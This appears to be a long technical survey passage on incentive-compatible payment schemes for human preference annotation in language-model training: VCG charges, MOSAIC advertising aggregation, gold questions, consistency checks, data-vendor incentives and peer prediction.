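Suppose each annotator $j$ reports a value $\hat v_j(o)$ for every possible outcome $o$, and the developer picks the outcome $o^*$ with the highest total. Annotator $i$ pays

$$p_i=\max_o\sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(o)\;-\;\sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(o^*)$$

The first term is the best total the others could have had if $i$ had stayed away, and the second is the total they actually get. Subtracting the charge from $i$'s true value gives

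$$u_i=\Big[v_i(o^*)+\sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(o^*)\Big]-\max_o\sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(o)$$

Annotator $i$ cannot affect the last term. Their report affects the bracket only by changing which outcome the developer picks, and if they report honestly, the developer picks the outcome that maximizes the bracket. No lie can do better, whatever the others report, so the rule is strategyproof.

In the first example of misreporting, Annotator 1 had weights (1, 0), Annotator 2 had weights (0, 1), and the outputs were a, with features (1/2, 1/2), and b, with features (3/4, 0). Without Annotator 1's report, the result would be a, so Annotator 1 pays only if their report changes it to b.

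| Annotator 1 reports | Output | Value to Annotator 1 | Charge | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the truth | a | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (1, −1) | b | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Honest annotators sometimes pay too. Without Annotator 2, the outcome would have been b, which is worth 3/4 to Annotator 1, instead of a, which is worth 1/2 to them. Annotator 2 therefore pays the difference, 1/4.

The annotator who faked a passion for emoji would have had to pay 9.999 for a gain of 0.01. People with a real passion would find the result worth the charge. In the allergy example, the rule includes the warning, which majority voting left out. Annotator 3, who values the warning at 5, pays 1, the combined loss of the two people who find it annoying. Total welfare, here the plain sum of everyone's true values, reaches its maximum of 2.25.

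That may be unfair, since the person with the allergy pays. The scheme also measures people's values in money and treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone. An annotator who cannot afford the charge has to understate how much they care.

### Sun and colleagues' charge for a shared model

Sun and colleagues apply the idea to groups that share one fine-tuned model. Their training rule subtracts a penalty for straying from the initial model, so the charge has to include the penalty as well. Let $W_{-i}(\pi)$ be the value of model $\pi$ to every group except $i$, minus the penalty. Group $i$ pays

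$$p_i=W_{-i}(\pi_{-i})-W_{-i}(\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the shared model and $\pi_{-i}$ is the model the developer would have trained without group $i$.

Leaving the penalty out of the payment would create a new reason to lie. In the two-hospital example with λ at 0.5, suppose Hospital 1 values output A at 1 and B at 0.6, while Hospital 2 values them at 0.5 and 1. If Hospital 1 paid only for the value that Hospital 2 loses, its utility would rise and fall with the two hospitals' total value, which is slightly higher for B. Hospital 1 could then gain 0.04 by claiming that B is perfect and A is worthless, the reverse of its real preference, because this would move the model further towards B than the penalty would allow under a truthful report.

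With the penalty included, honesty is best again:

| Hospital 1's report | Value | Charge | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.780 | 0.038 | 0.742 |
| Claims that B is worthless | 0.892 | 0.231 | 0.661 |
| Claims to be twice its size | 0.858 | 0.154 | 0.704 |

The last row matters because groups report their sizes as well as their ratings. The same charge makes honest reporting of both a group's best choice.

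An honest group also does at least as well as it would if it stayed out and used the resulting model for free. Hospital 1 would get 0.708 from a model trained only on Hospital 2's ratings, so taking part leaves it about 0.034 better off even after the charge.

### Why the charge is essentially unique

Sun and colleagues prove that a provider has hardly any choice of payment rule if the trained model changes smoothly with the reported ratings, as it does under the usual penalty. In that case, any two rules that make honest reporting a dominant strategy differ only by an amount that does not depend on the group's own report.

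If two groups have almost the same ratings but one group's honest report costs much more than the other's, the group charged more would submit the other's ratings instead. This limits the price difference in both directions, and as the two sets of ratings get closer, the limits leave room for only one price difference. Adding up many such small steps determines the price difference between any two sets of ratings.

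Group sizes are whole numbers, so they can't vary continuously. The proof instead links different sizes using a group that rates all outputs equally, because such a group has no effect on the model, whatever its size.

The externality payment is also the lowest charge that makes honesty dominant without ever requiring the provider to pay a group.

### Noisy ratings and the Llama tests

In practice, a provider works with estimates of the groups' ratings. If every output's estimated rating is within ε of the reported one, a group with $w$ members can gain at most $2w\varepsilon$ by misreporting its ratings. For a group of 1,000 and an ε of 0.01, that is 20 in total, or 0.02 per member on a scale where the favourite output is worth 1. The bound does not cover groups that lie about their size. It also depends on the largest error over all possible outputs, and a reward model that is accurate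 on ordinary text may still be badly wrong about unusual text.

The experiments used Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023. In one task, Group 1 wanted harmless answers from an assistant and Group 2 wanted funny ones. In the other, the two groups cared about the faithfulness and the overall quality of summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers used existing reward models to represent the groups, and set the ratio of group sizes at 3:7, 5:5 and 7:3.

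Training a new model for every possible report would have taken a lot of compute, so Sun and colleagues trained one model on each reward and averaged the models' parameters in different proportions. The training rule then chose from this finite set of models. Group 1 could overstate its size, or exaggerate its differences with Group 2 by subtracting some of Group 2's ratings from its own. Both lies raised the chosen model's value to Group 1, but in every case Group 1's charge rose by more, so it got the highest utility by reporting honestly.

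When groups are charged for their effect on others and the developer can search a fixed set of models completely, theory already guarantees that no group can gain by lying. The more informative finding is that such crude exaggeration benefits a group on real models when there is no charge. The tests included only two groups and these two kinds of lie, and no people decided what to report. In a real service, the groups' reports would also determine which models the provider could merge, so a group might gain by influencing that set.

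### Retraining the model without each group

To compute the charges exactly, the developer must train the model once with everyone and once more without each group. For 20 hospitals, that means 21 training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts.

The first uses the intermediate versions that developers normally save during training. The developer picks the saved version that is best for the others, so there is no need to train a new model without Hospital 1. The charge can't fall below zero because the final model is among the candidates. But Hospital 1's own report affected all the saved versions, so a lie could change the benchmark that determines its charge, and honesty is no longer guaranteed. Sun and colleagues think such a lie would be hard to plan.

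With the second shortcut, the developer trains a model without Hospital 1 but stops early. Hospital 1 can't influence this benchmark, so honesty remains its best choice in theory. However, the benchmark may be worse for the others than the final model. Under honest reports, the shared model is worth 0.772 to Hospital 2 after the penalty. If the partly trained model were worth only 0.75, Hospital 1's charge would be −0.022, so the developer would have to pay Hospital 1. This shortcut still requires one extra training run per group, though a shorter one.

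Neither shortcut removes the proof's assumption that the developer finds the best possible model for the reports. If training stops at a mediocre model, a group that knows which false report would lead to a better one has a reason to submit it.

### Charging advertisers for each reply

Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, deal with this problem without training a model. Their participants are advertisers who want a chatbot's reply to favour their products. Different advertisers may compete for each query, so fine-tuning would be impractical, and the platform may not have access to the model's weights.

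The MOSAIC mechanism first has a language model write several candidate replies without using advertisers' reported values. It then adds up the reported values of each candidate and draws one at random. A candidate's odds increase exponentially with its total value, and are also higher if the platform's ordinary model would be likely to give that reply. This second factor stands in for the interests of the user, who reports nothing and may not want advertising.

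Over a fixed set of candidates, this lottery exactly maximizes the total expected value minus a penalty for differing from the ordinary model. This exactness restores the step in the proof that fails when training is imperfect. As the number of candidates grows, the lottery's output approaches that of the best possible fine-tuned model.

Soumalias and colleagues derive the payments from a 1987 result by the economist Jean-Charles Rochet. As with Sun and colleagues' charge, the designers can freely choose one part of the payment, as long as it doesn't depend on the advertiser's own report. Soumalias and colleagues choose this part so that an advertiser's utility reflects the advertiser's contribution to social welfare. The mechanism is then only "almost" individually rational, meaning that an honest advertiser can sometimes lose by taking part.

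The later version, presented at NeurIPS 2025, reports high value for advertisers and high revenue for the platform with little computation. The experiments used publicly available models and two advertisers. MOSAIC avoids training, but the platform has to generate and score several candidates for every reply. Advertisers can have software score the candidates while the user waits. To use MOSAIC with human annotators, the platform would first have to fit a reward model to each person.

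### Probabilities and clicks instead of full ratings

All these charges require annotators to state a value for every outcome, which few people could do. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead ask annotators for a probability for each answer, and the developer combines these opinions into one. Annotators want the result to be close to their own opinion, so they have a reason to exaggerate. In one of the paper's examples, an annotator whose opinion is (0.6, 0.4) reports (13/15, 2/15).

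That is the ideal lie if, for instance, the developer averages two reports and the other annotator reports (1/3, 2/3). The average is then exactly (0.6, 0.4). Suppose each annotator's loss is the squared gap between the result and their own probability for the first answer. Averaging minimizes the total loss, so the externality payment applies:

| First annotator's report | Result for the first answer | Own loss | Charge | Loss plus charge |
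|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.467 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| (13/15, 2/15) | 0.600 | 0 | 0.071 | 0.071 |

The lie brings the annotator exactly the result they want, but it doubles their overall loss.

Park and colleagues prove that suitable charges make truthful reporting the best choice and that the resulting aggregation rule maximizes a measure of social welfare. That measure depends on how close the result is to people's opinions, not on how useful the trained model is to them. The experiments in the main text do not test the charges. The latest revision dates from May 2024.

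Pairwise choices can also provide enough information to set the payments. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025), a planner asks each participant to compare allocations in pairs, fits a linear cost function to the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, and computes VCG payments from the fitted costs. The test case is an electricity grid that pays households to shift their heating or laundry to other times. People can say which change they would rather make, but not what each would cost them in euros.

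With $d$ features and $K$ comparisons per participant, nobody can gain more than roughly

$$d\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{K}}$$

by misreporting, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors. Four times as many comparisons halve this limit. The guarantee requires more than $d(d+1)/2$ comparisons, or more than 55 for 10 features, and the planner must choose the pairs carefully so that they cover all the features well. The number of possible allocations doesn't matter. The guarantee also holds however participants lie, even if they change strategy as they go.

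An honest participant might lose by taking part, but no more than the same limit. If the planner repeats the process over $T$ rounds and learns as it goes, the total shortfall grows as $T^{2/3}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

Clicks show how large a preference is only relative to how random the person's choices are. To convert clicks into dollar values, Landolt and colleagues assume that the planner knows how random each participant's choices are. This is a strong assumption for annotators. If two people value an accurate answer at the same dollar amount but one clicks twice as consistently, the fitted weights will make that person's stake look twice as large. The charges will then be wrong for both, and honest reporting may no longer be their best strategy.

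### Who would pay

Hospitals that buy a shared model are the most natural candidates for such charges. They expect a bill, they use the model, and they can put at least a rough price on its quality. Advertisers already pay for influence. Users of a free chatbot pay for neither the model nor influence over it. For paying subscribers, a company might offer a discount and deduct the charge from it.

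Hired annotators expect to be paid. Park and colleagues suggest that a charge could take the form of a tax or of negative pay. A developer could also pay a fixed wage and subtract the charge. If the wage is $F$, the annotator's utility is

$$F+v_i(o^*)-p_i$$

and since $F$ is the same whatever they report, it drops out of every comparison between honesty and a lie. With a wage of 1, Annotator 1 from the first example would have 1.5 after an honest report and 1.25 after the lie. The wage may even depend on what the other annotators report, as long as it doesn't depend on the annotator's own report.

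Annotators might still object to wages that fall because their honest opinion changed the result. The charge also gives the wrong incentive to annotators who never use the model. Every outcome is worth zero to them, so they can avoid all charges by reporting no preference. That report is honest in the theory, but the developer hired them to judge the answers, and needs gold questions or peer prediction to get careful work from them.

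### Budgets, collusion and false identities

The charges are based on harm to others and are unrelated to the cost of training. The two honest hospitals together pay only about 0.1. If both rated A at 1 and B at 0, they would together pay about 0.07, and only because each pulls the model further from its starting point, which raises the penalty. A fixed membership fee can raise more. If each hospital would otherwise have no model, both would still gain after a fee of 0.5, and the fee wouldn't affect what they report.

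However, the provider has to set that fee without knowing how much each group values the model. Sun and colleagues construct a case in which the initial model almost never gives one group's favourite output and all the other groups oppose that output. The shared model is then worth almost nothing to this group, so nearly any extra fee would drive it away. Therefore, no extra fee can be both substantial and acceptable to every group in all circumstances, even if it depends on the other groups' reports.

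Returning the money to participants can also give them a reason to lie. Suppose the developer gives Annotator 2's charge of 1/4 to Annotator 1, who then has 3/4 in total. If Annotator 1 reports (1.9, 0) instead of (1, 0), output a still wins, but Annotator 2 appears to cause more harm and pays 0.475, which goes to Annotator 1. To avoid this, the developer can keep the money or base each person's refund only on the others' reports.

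The proof compares one person's honest report with that person's lies, so it doesn't rule out gains from collusion. Suppose Annotators 1 and 3 both have weights (1, 0), while Annotator 2 has weights (0, 2). With honest reports, a wins with a total of 2 against 1.5 for b. If Annotator 1 alone reports (5, 0), b wins, but the charge of 0.75 leaves them with nothing. If Annotators 1 and 3 both report (5, 0), b wins and neither pays, because b would still win if either of them withdrew. Each gets 3/4 instead of the 1/2 they would get by reporting honestly, and Annotator 2 loses 1.

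One participant can do the same with a second account. Doubling its reported size left Hospital 1 worse off, but it gains by enrolling as two separate hospitals that each claim B is worthless. The model then gives A 95% of the time. Each enrolment makes the other look less responsible for the change, so together they pay only 0.17. The hospital ends up with a utility of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for honesty. A provider can easily check whether a hospital exists, but would find it much harder to check that every account on a public chatbot belongs to a different person.

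## Gold questions and the incentives of annotation companies

To get careful work from hired annotators who never use the model, a company can mix in questions whose answers it already knows, called gold questions, and base pay on how accurately the annotators answer them.

### The price of a guess

Suppose judging one pair of answers properly costs an annotator $0.50 worth of effort. The company checks 5% of the tasks, and an annotator who guesses fails half the checks. Each guess saves $0.50 and has a 2.5% chance of failing a check, so the penalty for a failure deters guessing only if

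$$\text{penalty}\ \ge\ \frac{\text{cost of honest work}}{\text{share checked}\times\text{chance that a guess fails}}=\frac{0.50}{0.05\times0.5}=20$$

or $20 per failed check. If the company checks half as many tasks, the penalty has to double. For an annotator who copies from an AI tool that gets nine in ten gold questions right, it would have to be $100.

A company that hires people online can refuse to pay them but can rarely fine them. If it withholds only the pay for the failed task, every task must pay at least $20, forty times the cost of the effort. Withholding the pay for a whole batch is much less expensive. In a batch of 20 tasks with one hidden gold question, passing must still be worth $20 more than failing. A company that could fine annotators would pay $10 for a pass and charge $10 for a failure, which would exactly cover an honest annotator's work, but without fines it has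 to pay $20 for a pass and nothing for a failure, twice the cost of the work.

Larger batches remove most of this extra expense, because someone who guesses throughout is very unlikely to get every gold question right:

| Tasks in the batch | Gold questions | Lowest pay that deters guessing | Pay per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | $20.00 | $1.00 |
| 40 | 2 | $26.67 | $0.67 |
| 100 | 5 | $51.61 | $0.52 |
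| 200 | 10 | $100.10 | $0.50 |

These figures hold only if careful annotators never fail a gold question. If they fail 2% of gold questions, they have an 18% chance of losing their pay for the whole batch of 200. Allowing a couple of mistakes would be fairer, but annotators can exploit that allowance.

### Working just hard enough to pass

Suppose the company pays $110 for the batch of 200 only if the annotator gets at least eight of the ten gold questions right. A careful annotator passes 99.9% of the time, and one who guesses on every task passes 5% of the time. But an annotator who guesses on a fifth of the tasks still passes 90% of the time, saving $20 worth of effort and losing only about $11 in expected pay.

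Liu and colleagues show that adding gold questions cures this problem slowly. In their model, the company pays a base wage plus a bonus $W$ if the annotator's estimated quality on $n$ gold questions reaches a pass mark $\tau$. In the simplest case, each gold question yields a score equal to the annotator's true quality $\theta$ plus random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the company averages the scores. A small increase in quality then raises the annotator's expected bonus at the rate

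$$W\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi}}\;e^{-n(\theta-\tau)^2/2}$$

This is large near the pass mark and almost zero well above it. The annotator stops improving when it equals the cost of a little more quality, $e$, which leaves a safety margin of

$$\theta-\tau=\sqrt{\frac{\log n+2\log(W/e)-\log 2\pi}{n}}$$

Suppose $W$ and $e$ are equal. With 100 gold questions, the annotator keeps a margin of 0.17 and misses the bonus 4.8% of the time. If the annotator kept the same margin with 400 questions, that rate would fall to 0.04%. But the annotator sees that the test is more accurate, so they reduce the margin to 0.10 and miss the bonus 2.1% of the time.

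In general, the chance of missing the bonus falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$, whereas it would fall exponentially if effort stayed fixed. The company can raise the pass mark to maintain the quality it wants, but an annotator who works as the company hoped will still miss the bonus with this probability. Because people dislike uncertain pay, the company has to offer more to compensate them, and this extra cost shrinks at the same slow rate.

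Paying in proportion to the share of correct answers is more efficient. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *How Humans Help LLMs*, a related paper by much the same team, that the extra cost then falls as $1/n$ and that no payment rule can make it fall faster. But a proportional rule gives the company less definite control over the quality an annotator chooses. If annotators are indifferent to risk, a single gold question is enough, but only if the company can set base pay at any level, including below zero, like the fine in the 20-task example.

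### Choosing the questions, and a test with 90 annotators

Liu and colleagues derive two requirements for gold questions from their model. A gold question needs a clear answer, because an annotator who fails a disputed question may honestly disagree with the expected answer. Gold questions must also look like the other tasks, or annotators will save their effort for the gold questions.

Their method uses an existing reward model to find suitable questions. For each pair of outputs, the reward model gives a probability $\hat p$ that people prefer the first, and the method computes

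$$\text{certainty}=2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|$$

Liu and colleagues' method for choosing gold questions keeps the pairs of responses about which a reward model is most certain. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model agreed with the recorded preference for over 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. Some answer keys could still be wrong, which would penalize careful annotators. If 5% were wrong, an annotator who made no mistakes would get a perfect score on ten gold questions only about 60% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts review the selected pairs before anyone uses them.

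They then recruited 90 annotators on Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each annotator did nine tasks, choosing the safer of two answers in each. Two of the tasks were gold questions, and annotators who got both right earned a bonus. Half the annotators saw ordinary-looking gold questions that the method had selected. The other half saw the same two questions with an added line telling them which answer to pick, a common attention check in surveys. The other seven tasks also had fairly clear answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy on them.

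| Type of gold question | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Told which answer to pick | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The experiment doesn't support Liu and colleagues' interpretation of the larger gap as a sign that realistic gold questions influence annotators more strongly. Careful people pass gold questions and also do well on other tasks, so a gap would appear even if the questions had no effect on anyone's effort. Testing whether gold questions cause better work would have required a group without them, but every annotator in the study faced gold questions and could earn the bonus.

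The result is reasonable but modest evidence that gold questions help identify careful annotators. With seven tasks per person, the larger gap amounts to less than one extra correct answer. Two gold questions are also far too few for decisions about pay, since someone who guesses passes both a quarter of the time.

### What gold questions miss

Gold questions only work while annotators can't recognize them. If a company reuses a small set, annotators can learn which questions are in it, and they learn faster if they compare notes. Liu and colleagues recommend using a few tens to a hundred questions, partly for this reason. Their two requirements also conflict, because when most tasks are close calls, an obvious answer may reveal a gold question. In the Prolific experiment, a reward model assigned more than 99.99% probability to one answer for each gold question.

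AI tools are a newer problem. The method selects questions that are easy for a reward model, and they will probably be easy for an annotator's chatbot too. Annotators who leave all their judging to a chatbot may therefore pass more reliably than those who read everything themselves, so a company that wants independent human opinions has to detect the tools in some other way. AI help isn't always harmful, though. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a large collection of preference data, found that people working with language models judged more accurately than people working alone, especially on tasks with objective answers.

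The most serious limitation of gold questions is that they can't deter annotators with a stake in the model from lying about disputed subjects. If an annotator wants a chatbot to favour rent caps, they can answer every gold question about smuggling weapons or bullying a classmate honestly, because they have no reason to lie there. They lie only when two answers disagree about rent caps, and a good gold question never covers such a disputed subject. The company therefore checks none of those tasks, so by the deterrence formula no penalty is large enough. The annotator can tell from the subject alone where lying is safe, without needing to identify individual gold questions.

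Gold questions about rent caps would penalize annotators who sincerely disagree with the company's answer, and annotators with an agenda could learn that answer and give it. A perfect score on gold questions is therefore no evidence that an annotator's political judgments are honest.

### Asking the same question twice

An expert can check ordinary tasks that have no answer key, but when opinions differ, the expert's disagreement reveals little. *How Humans Help LLMs* measures how little. Let $\eta$ be the share of tasks an annotator judges carefully, and suppose they toss a coin on the rest. The chance that the annotator and the expert agree is

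$$\frac{1+c\,\eta}{2},\qquad c=\text{average of }4\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(p_e-\tfrac12\right)$$

where $p$ and $p_e$ are the chances that a careful annotator and the expert prefer the first output. If both are 70% on a typical question, $c$ is 0.16. The expert then agrees with a fully careful annotator 58% of the time and with one who tosses a coin on a fifth of the tasks 56.4% of the time. Telling those two annotators apart with a 5% risk of error either way would take roughly 10,000 checks.

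Even an ideal checker who knew the true probabilities would need 100 to 500 checks per annotator on three of the four real datasets in the paper. An annotator might do 1,000 tasks a week. A company that could afford to have experts recheck several hundred of those tasks might as well have the experts do the annotation.

The paper proposes repeating some tasks to check whether annotators give the same answer both times. The same formula applies with $c$ replaced by $1-\delta$, where $\delta/2$ is the chance that a careful annotator gives a different answer the second time. If that chance is 5%, the fully careful annotator is consistent on 95% of repeats and the slightly careless one on 86%. About 110 repeats are enough to distinguish them, and the company doesn't need an expert or an answer key.

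Repeating tasks costs fairly little. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's tasks, with at least 20 other tasks in between so that people are less likely to remember their first answer. At their price of $0.50 per annotation, adding 500 repeats to 10,000 ordinary annotations would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

Consistency checks rely on careless answers being random. An annotator who always picks the longer answer saves just as much effort as one who answers at random, and is perfectly consistent. Annotators who use an AI tool that gives the same verdict each time, or who always favour rent caps, are also consistent. The checks therefore miss people who follow a simple rule, whether out of laziness or conviction.

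### Honest annotators who contradict themselves

People who act in good faith can also fail consistency checks. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, people rated chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, they rated how harmful requests were.

Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM where the same annotator had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 of these involved content that nobody would have a real opinion about. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14, the annotator seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such an answer can seem balanced at one time and evasive at another.

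Wording affected annotators' ratings in PluriHarms. The same annotator's ratings of two requests that meant the same thing differed by more than 15 points in 29% of pairs and by more than 30 in 17%. One annotator gave a score of 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

Some of this inconsistency could still be carelessness. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that it persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and that it varied with content and wording. The first argument is weaker, because an annotator who saves effort strategically would take care over exactly those checks. The second is better, because someone who answers at random should be about as inconsistent on one subject as on another.

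A company that pays by consistency needs many more repeated questions when careful annotators often change their answers. If they change their answer on 25% of repeats instead of 5%, the company needs about 860 repeats instead of 110 to distinguish a fully careful annotator from one who guesses on a fifth of the tasks. A strict pass mark would also deny pay to many honest annotators.

Excluding inconsistent annotators also shifts the data in a particular direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half, so a developer who kept only the consistent half would probably train a more cautious model. The finding that 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm flipped appears to combine two comparisons. In simulations with panels of five annotators, panels from the consistent half reversed the verdict of panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts,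 and panels from the inconsistent half reversed it on 11, for a total of 28 of the dataset's 150 prompts. If the figure does combine them, removing the inconsistent half would have flipped only about 11% of verdicts. Some close verdicts would also flip between any two panels of five.

### How vendors and annotators are paid

When a laboratory buys annotations from a data vendor such as Scale AI, Surge AI or Mercor, the effect of gold questions depends on the vendor's incentives as well as the annotators', because the vendor may not want what the laboratory wants.

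The calculation at the start of this section assumed pay per task, but experts often work by the hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes advertisements offering that rate to civil rights attorneys. Annotators on an hourly wage earn nothing extra by guessing quickly, but they can have an AI tool do the judging and still be paid for the time. According to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal* that contractors must install time-tracking software and that the company had caught some using AI to rate AI outputs. The contractors in Cox's report lost their jobs for the same practices. Time-tracking software can't establish whether someone thought about a task during the time it recorded.

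Vendors can also make careful work harder. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes the Guardian's account of an annotator at GlobalLogic, which rates answers for Google. Her time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of around 500 words each, and she began to doubt the quality of her work. A larger penalty for failing gold questions would not have helped her, because she lacked time.

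For hourly annotators, the main penalty is losing the job. Someone who earns $45 an hour, could earn $20 elsewhere and works 20 hours a week loses $5,000 if the vendor dismisses them from a project with ten weeks left. That is a strong deterrent, but only if annotators expect the project to last. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows a Mercor annotator called Katya. Her first project stopped two days after she joined, and a manager cancelled it a few days later. Annotators who expect only two more days of work would lose about $200 if dismissed, so vendors that end projects without warning weaken their main deterrent.

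Nobody told Katya whose model she was training, either. Managers spoke only of "the client". This secrecy makes it harder for an annotator to target a particular company's model, but someone who wants chatbots in general to favour rent caps might not care which one they influence, and might even accept lower pay to do it.

### Who sees the poor work

The vendor usually knows most about the quality of the work. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, *Business Insider* found that Scale AI had left thousands of pages of project documents open to anyone with the link. Some spreadsheets labelled contractors "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", and some recorded that the company had banned people by mistake. Annotators often know much less about how the vendor judges them, and a penalty can't deter them if they don't know what triggers it. *Ghost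 Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union Communications Workers of America, lists unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work among American data workers' complaints.

A laboratory can measure what share of a vendor's data it rejects. Buteau, in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, lists measuring acceptance rates as one of the jobs that somebody in the chain has to do. But the rejection rate covers only the faults the laboratory notices, so it leaves out poor work that the vendor knowingly delivered and the laboratory missed.

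The deterrence calculation explains why a vendor might do that. Suppose replacing a bad label costs the vendor $1, and the laboratory inspects 2% of the labels and recognizes half of the bad ones it inspects. Each bad label then has a 1% chance of discovery, so the laboratory would have to charge the vendor at least $100 for each bad label it found. Refunding the label's price, perhaps $2, would be far too little to deter the vendor.

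However, vendors have more to lose than annotators do. A vendor that passes on 1,000 bad labels saves $1,000, and the laboratory finds about ten of them. If the next contract would bring a profit of $100,000, the vendor loses money on average when those ten discoveries raise the chance of losing that contract by more than one percentage point. This deterrent works best for mathematics or code, where a laboratory can prove that a label is wrong. For matters of taste or politics, the laboratory may be unable to tell a careless label from an honest minority opinion, so the vendor risks little.

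Scale AI's work for Google is the best-documented failure. Futurism, drawing on internal documents that *Inc.* obtained, described a programme called "Bulba Experts" that was supposed to employ specialists. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted large amounts of gibberish, false information and text written by GPT models. Many of them still got paid, so for them the penalty in the deterrence formula was zero. The documents are stronger evidence about how Scale AI paid its contractors than about the effect on Google's models, since a vendor can pay for bad work and still remove it before delivery.

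Competition can reward companies that check their data better. Edwin Chen founded Surge AI after working at Google, Twitter and Facebook. *Feeding the machine* reports that the mislabelled data vendors supplied there had dismayed him. Surge has since become one of the industry's largest suppliers. Scale AI now advertises its quality too. Axios' *Scale AI CEO Jason Droege pushes "reliability" reality* (2026) reports on a company memo titled "The Reliability Race".

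Meta took a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025, according to the same article. Because Meta trains its own models, it might benefit if Scale sold poor data to its rivals. There is no public evidence that Meta has used its stake to bring this about, but the conflict of interest is a reason for customers to check the data themselves.

A laboratory can measure the failure rate of a vendor's annotators by hiding its own gold questions in the tasks it sends. It can also ask for every label, including those the vendor rejected, with a code for each annotator. The vendor then can't conceal a high failure rate by selectively deleting labels, provided that it can't identify the laboratory's questions. If it could, it would give them to its best annotators and the rest of the batch to its cheapest.

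## Paying annotators by comparing their answers with those of others

Nobody can write an answer key for questions of taste or politics, so the company can't use gold questions to check most of this work. Peer prediction needs no key, because the company bases each annotator's pay on how their report compares with those of others. It is hard to find a comparison that rewards careful work and not just agreement.

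### Why paying for matches fails

Suppose a company has annotators label chatbot answers safe or unsafe, and pays a dollar whenever two annotators' labels match. One answer in ten is unsafe, and a careful annotator labels any answer correctly 80% of the time. Two careful annotators match on 68% of answers. If everyone labels every answer safe without reading it, they match every time.

Annotators have a reason to lie even when everyone else is honest. Unsafe answers are rare, so an annotator who judges an answer unsafe is probably mistaken. A second careful annotator would agree only 38% of the time, so the first is more likely to earn the dollar by labelling the answer safe, which succeeds 62% of the time.

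Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser solved this second problem in 2005, in the paper that gave peer prediction its name. Their scheme treats each label as a prediction of the chance that the next annotator will say "unsafe". That chance is 38% if the label is "unsafe" and 22% if it is "safe". If the company penalizes the squared error of that prediction, honesty is the best choice as long as the others are honest. But the company has to know how common unsafe answers are and how accurate annotators are.

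Prelec's 2004 "Bayesian truth serum" avoids that requirement by asking annotators for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. When a response really is unsafe, 80% of careful annotators say so, but on average they predict that only about 35% will, so "unsafe" earns a bonus. The extra question makes each task longer, and the guarantee strictly requires an infinite number of annotators.

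In 2013 Dasgupta and Ghosh went back to asking for labels alone, but used several tasks. Their scheme gives an annotator a point for matching a peer's label on the same task and subtracts one if the annotator's label matches the peer's label on a different task. If both always say "safe", their labels match in both comparisons and they earn nothing.

| Scheme | Is there a truthful equilibrium? | Average score if all are honest | Average score if all say "safe" |
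|---|---|---|---|
| One point per match | No | 0.68 | 1 |
| Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser | Yes | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | Yes | 0.06 | 0 |

Saying "safe" every time is still an equilibrium in all three schemes. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, explain that this is inevitable because an annotator gains nothing by reading if the other annotators' reports don't depend on what they read. Dasgupta and Ghosh made this equilibrium pay less than the truthful one. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extends a slightly weaker version of this guarantee to tasks with more than two possible answers.

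### Rewarding clicks that fit together

Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme requires tasks to be interchangeable before anyone looks at them. Comparisons of outputs don't meet this requirement because they depend on one another. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, then A probably beats C. Chen, Feng and Yu's *Carrot and Stick* (2024) uses this dependence to set annotators' pay.

Suppose annotator $i$ compares outputs $a$ and $a'$. The company picks a third output, $a''$, and finds one peer who compared $a''$ with $a'$ and another who compared $a''$ with $a$. Write each click as 1 if the annotator chose the first output of the pair and −1 if they chose the second. The bonus-penalty payment is

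$$M_i=s_i s_j-s_i s_k$$

where $s_j$ is the first peer's click and $s_k$ the second's. The annotator gets 2 for matching only the first peer, −2 for matching only the second, and 0 otherwise.

The payment rewards clicks that fit a consistent ranking. If $a''$ beat $a'$ but lost to $a$ in the peers' clicks, then $a$ should beat $a'$, and the annotator gains 2 for choosing $a$ or loses 2 for choosing $a'$. If $a''$ beat both or lost to both, the peers' clicks don't determine the order of $a$ and $a'$, and the payment is zero.

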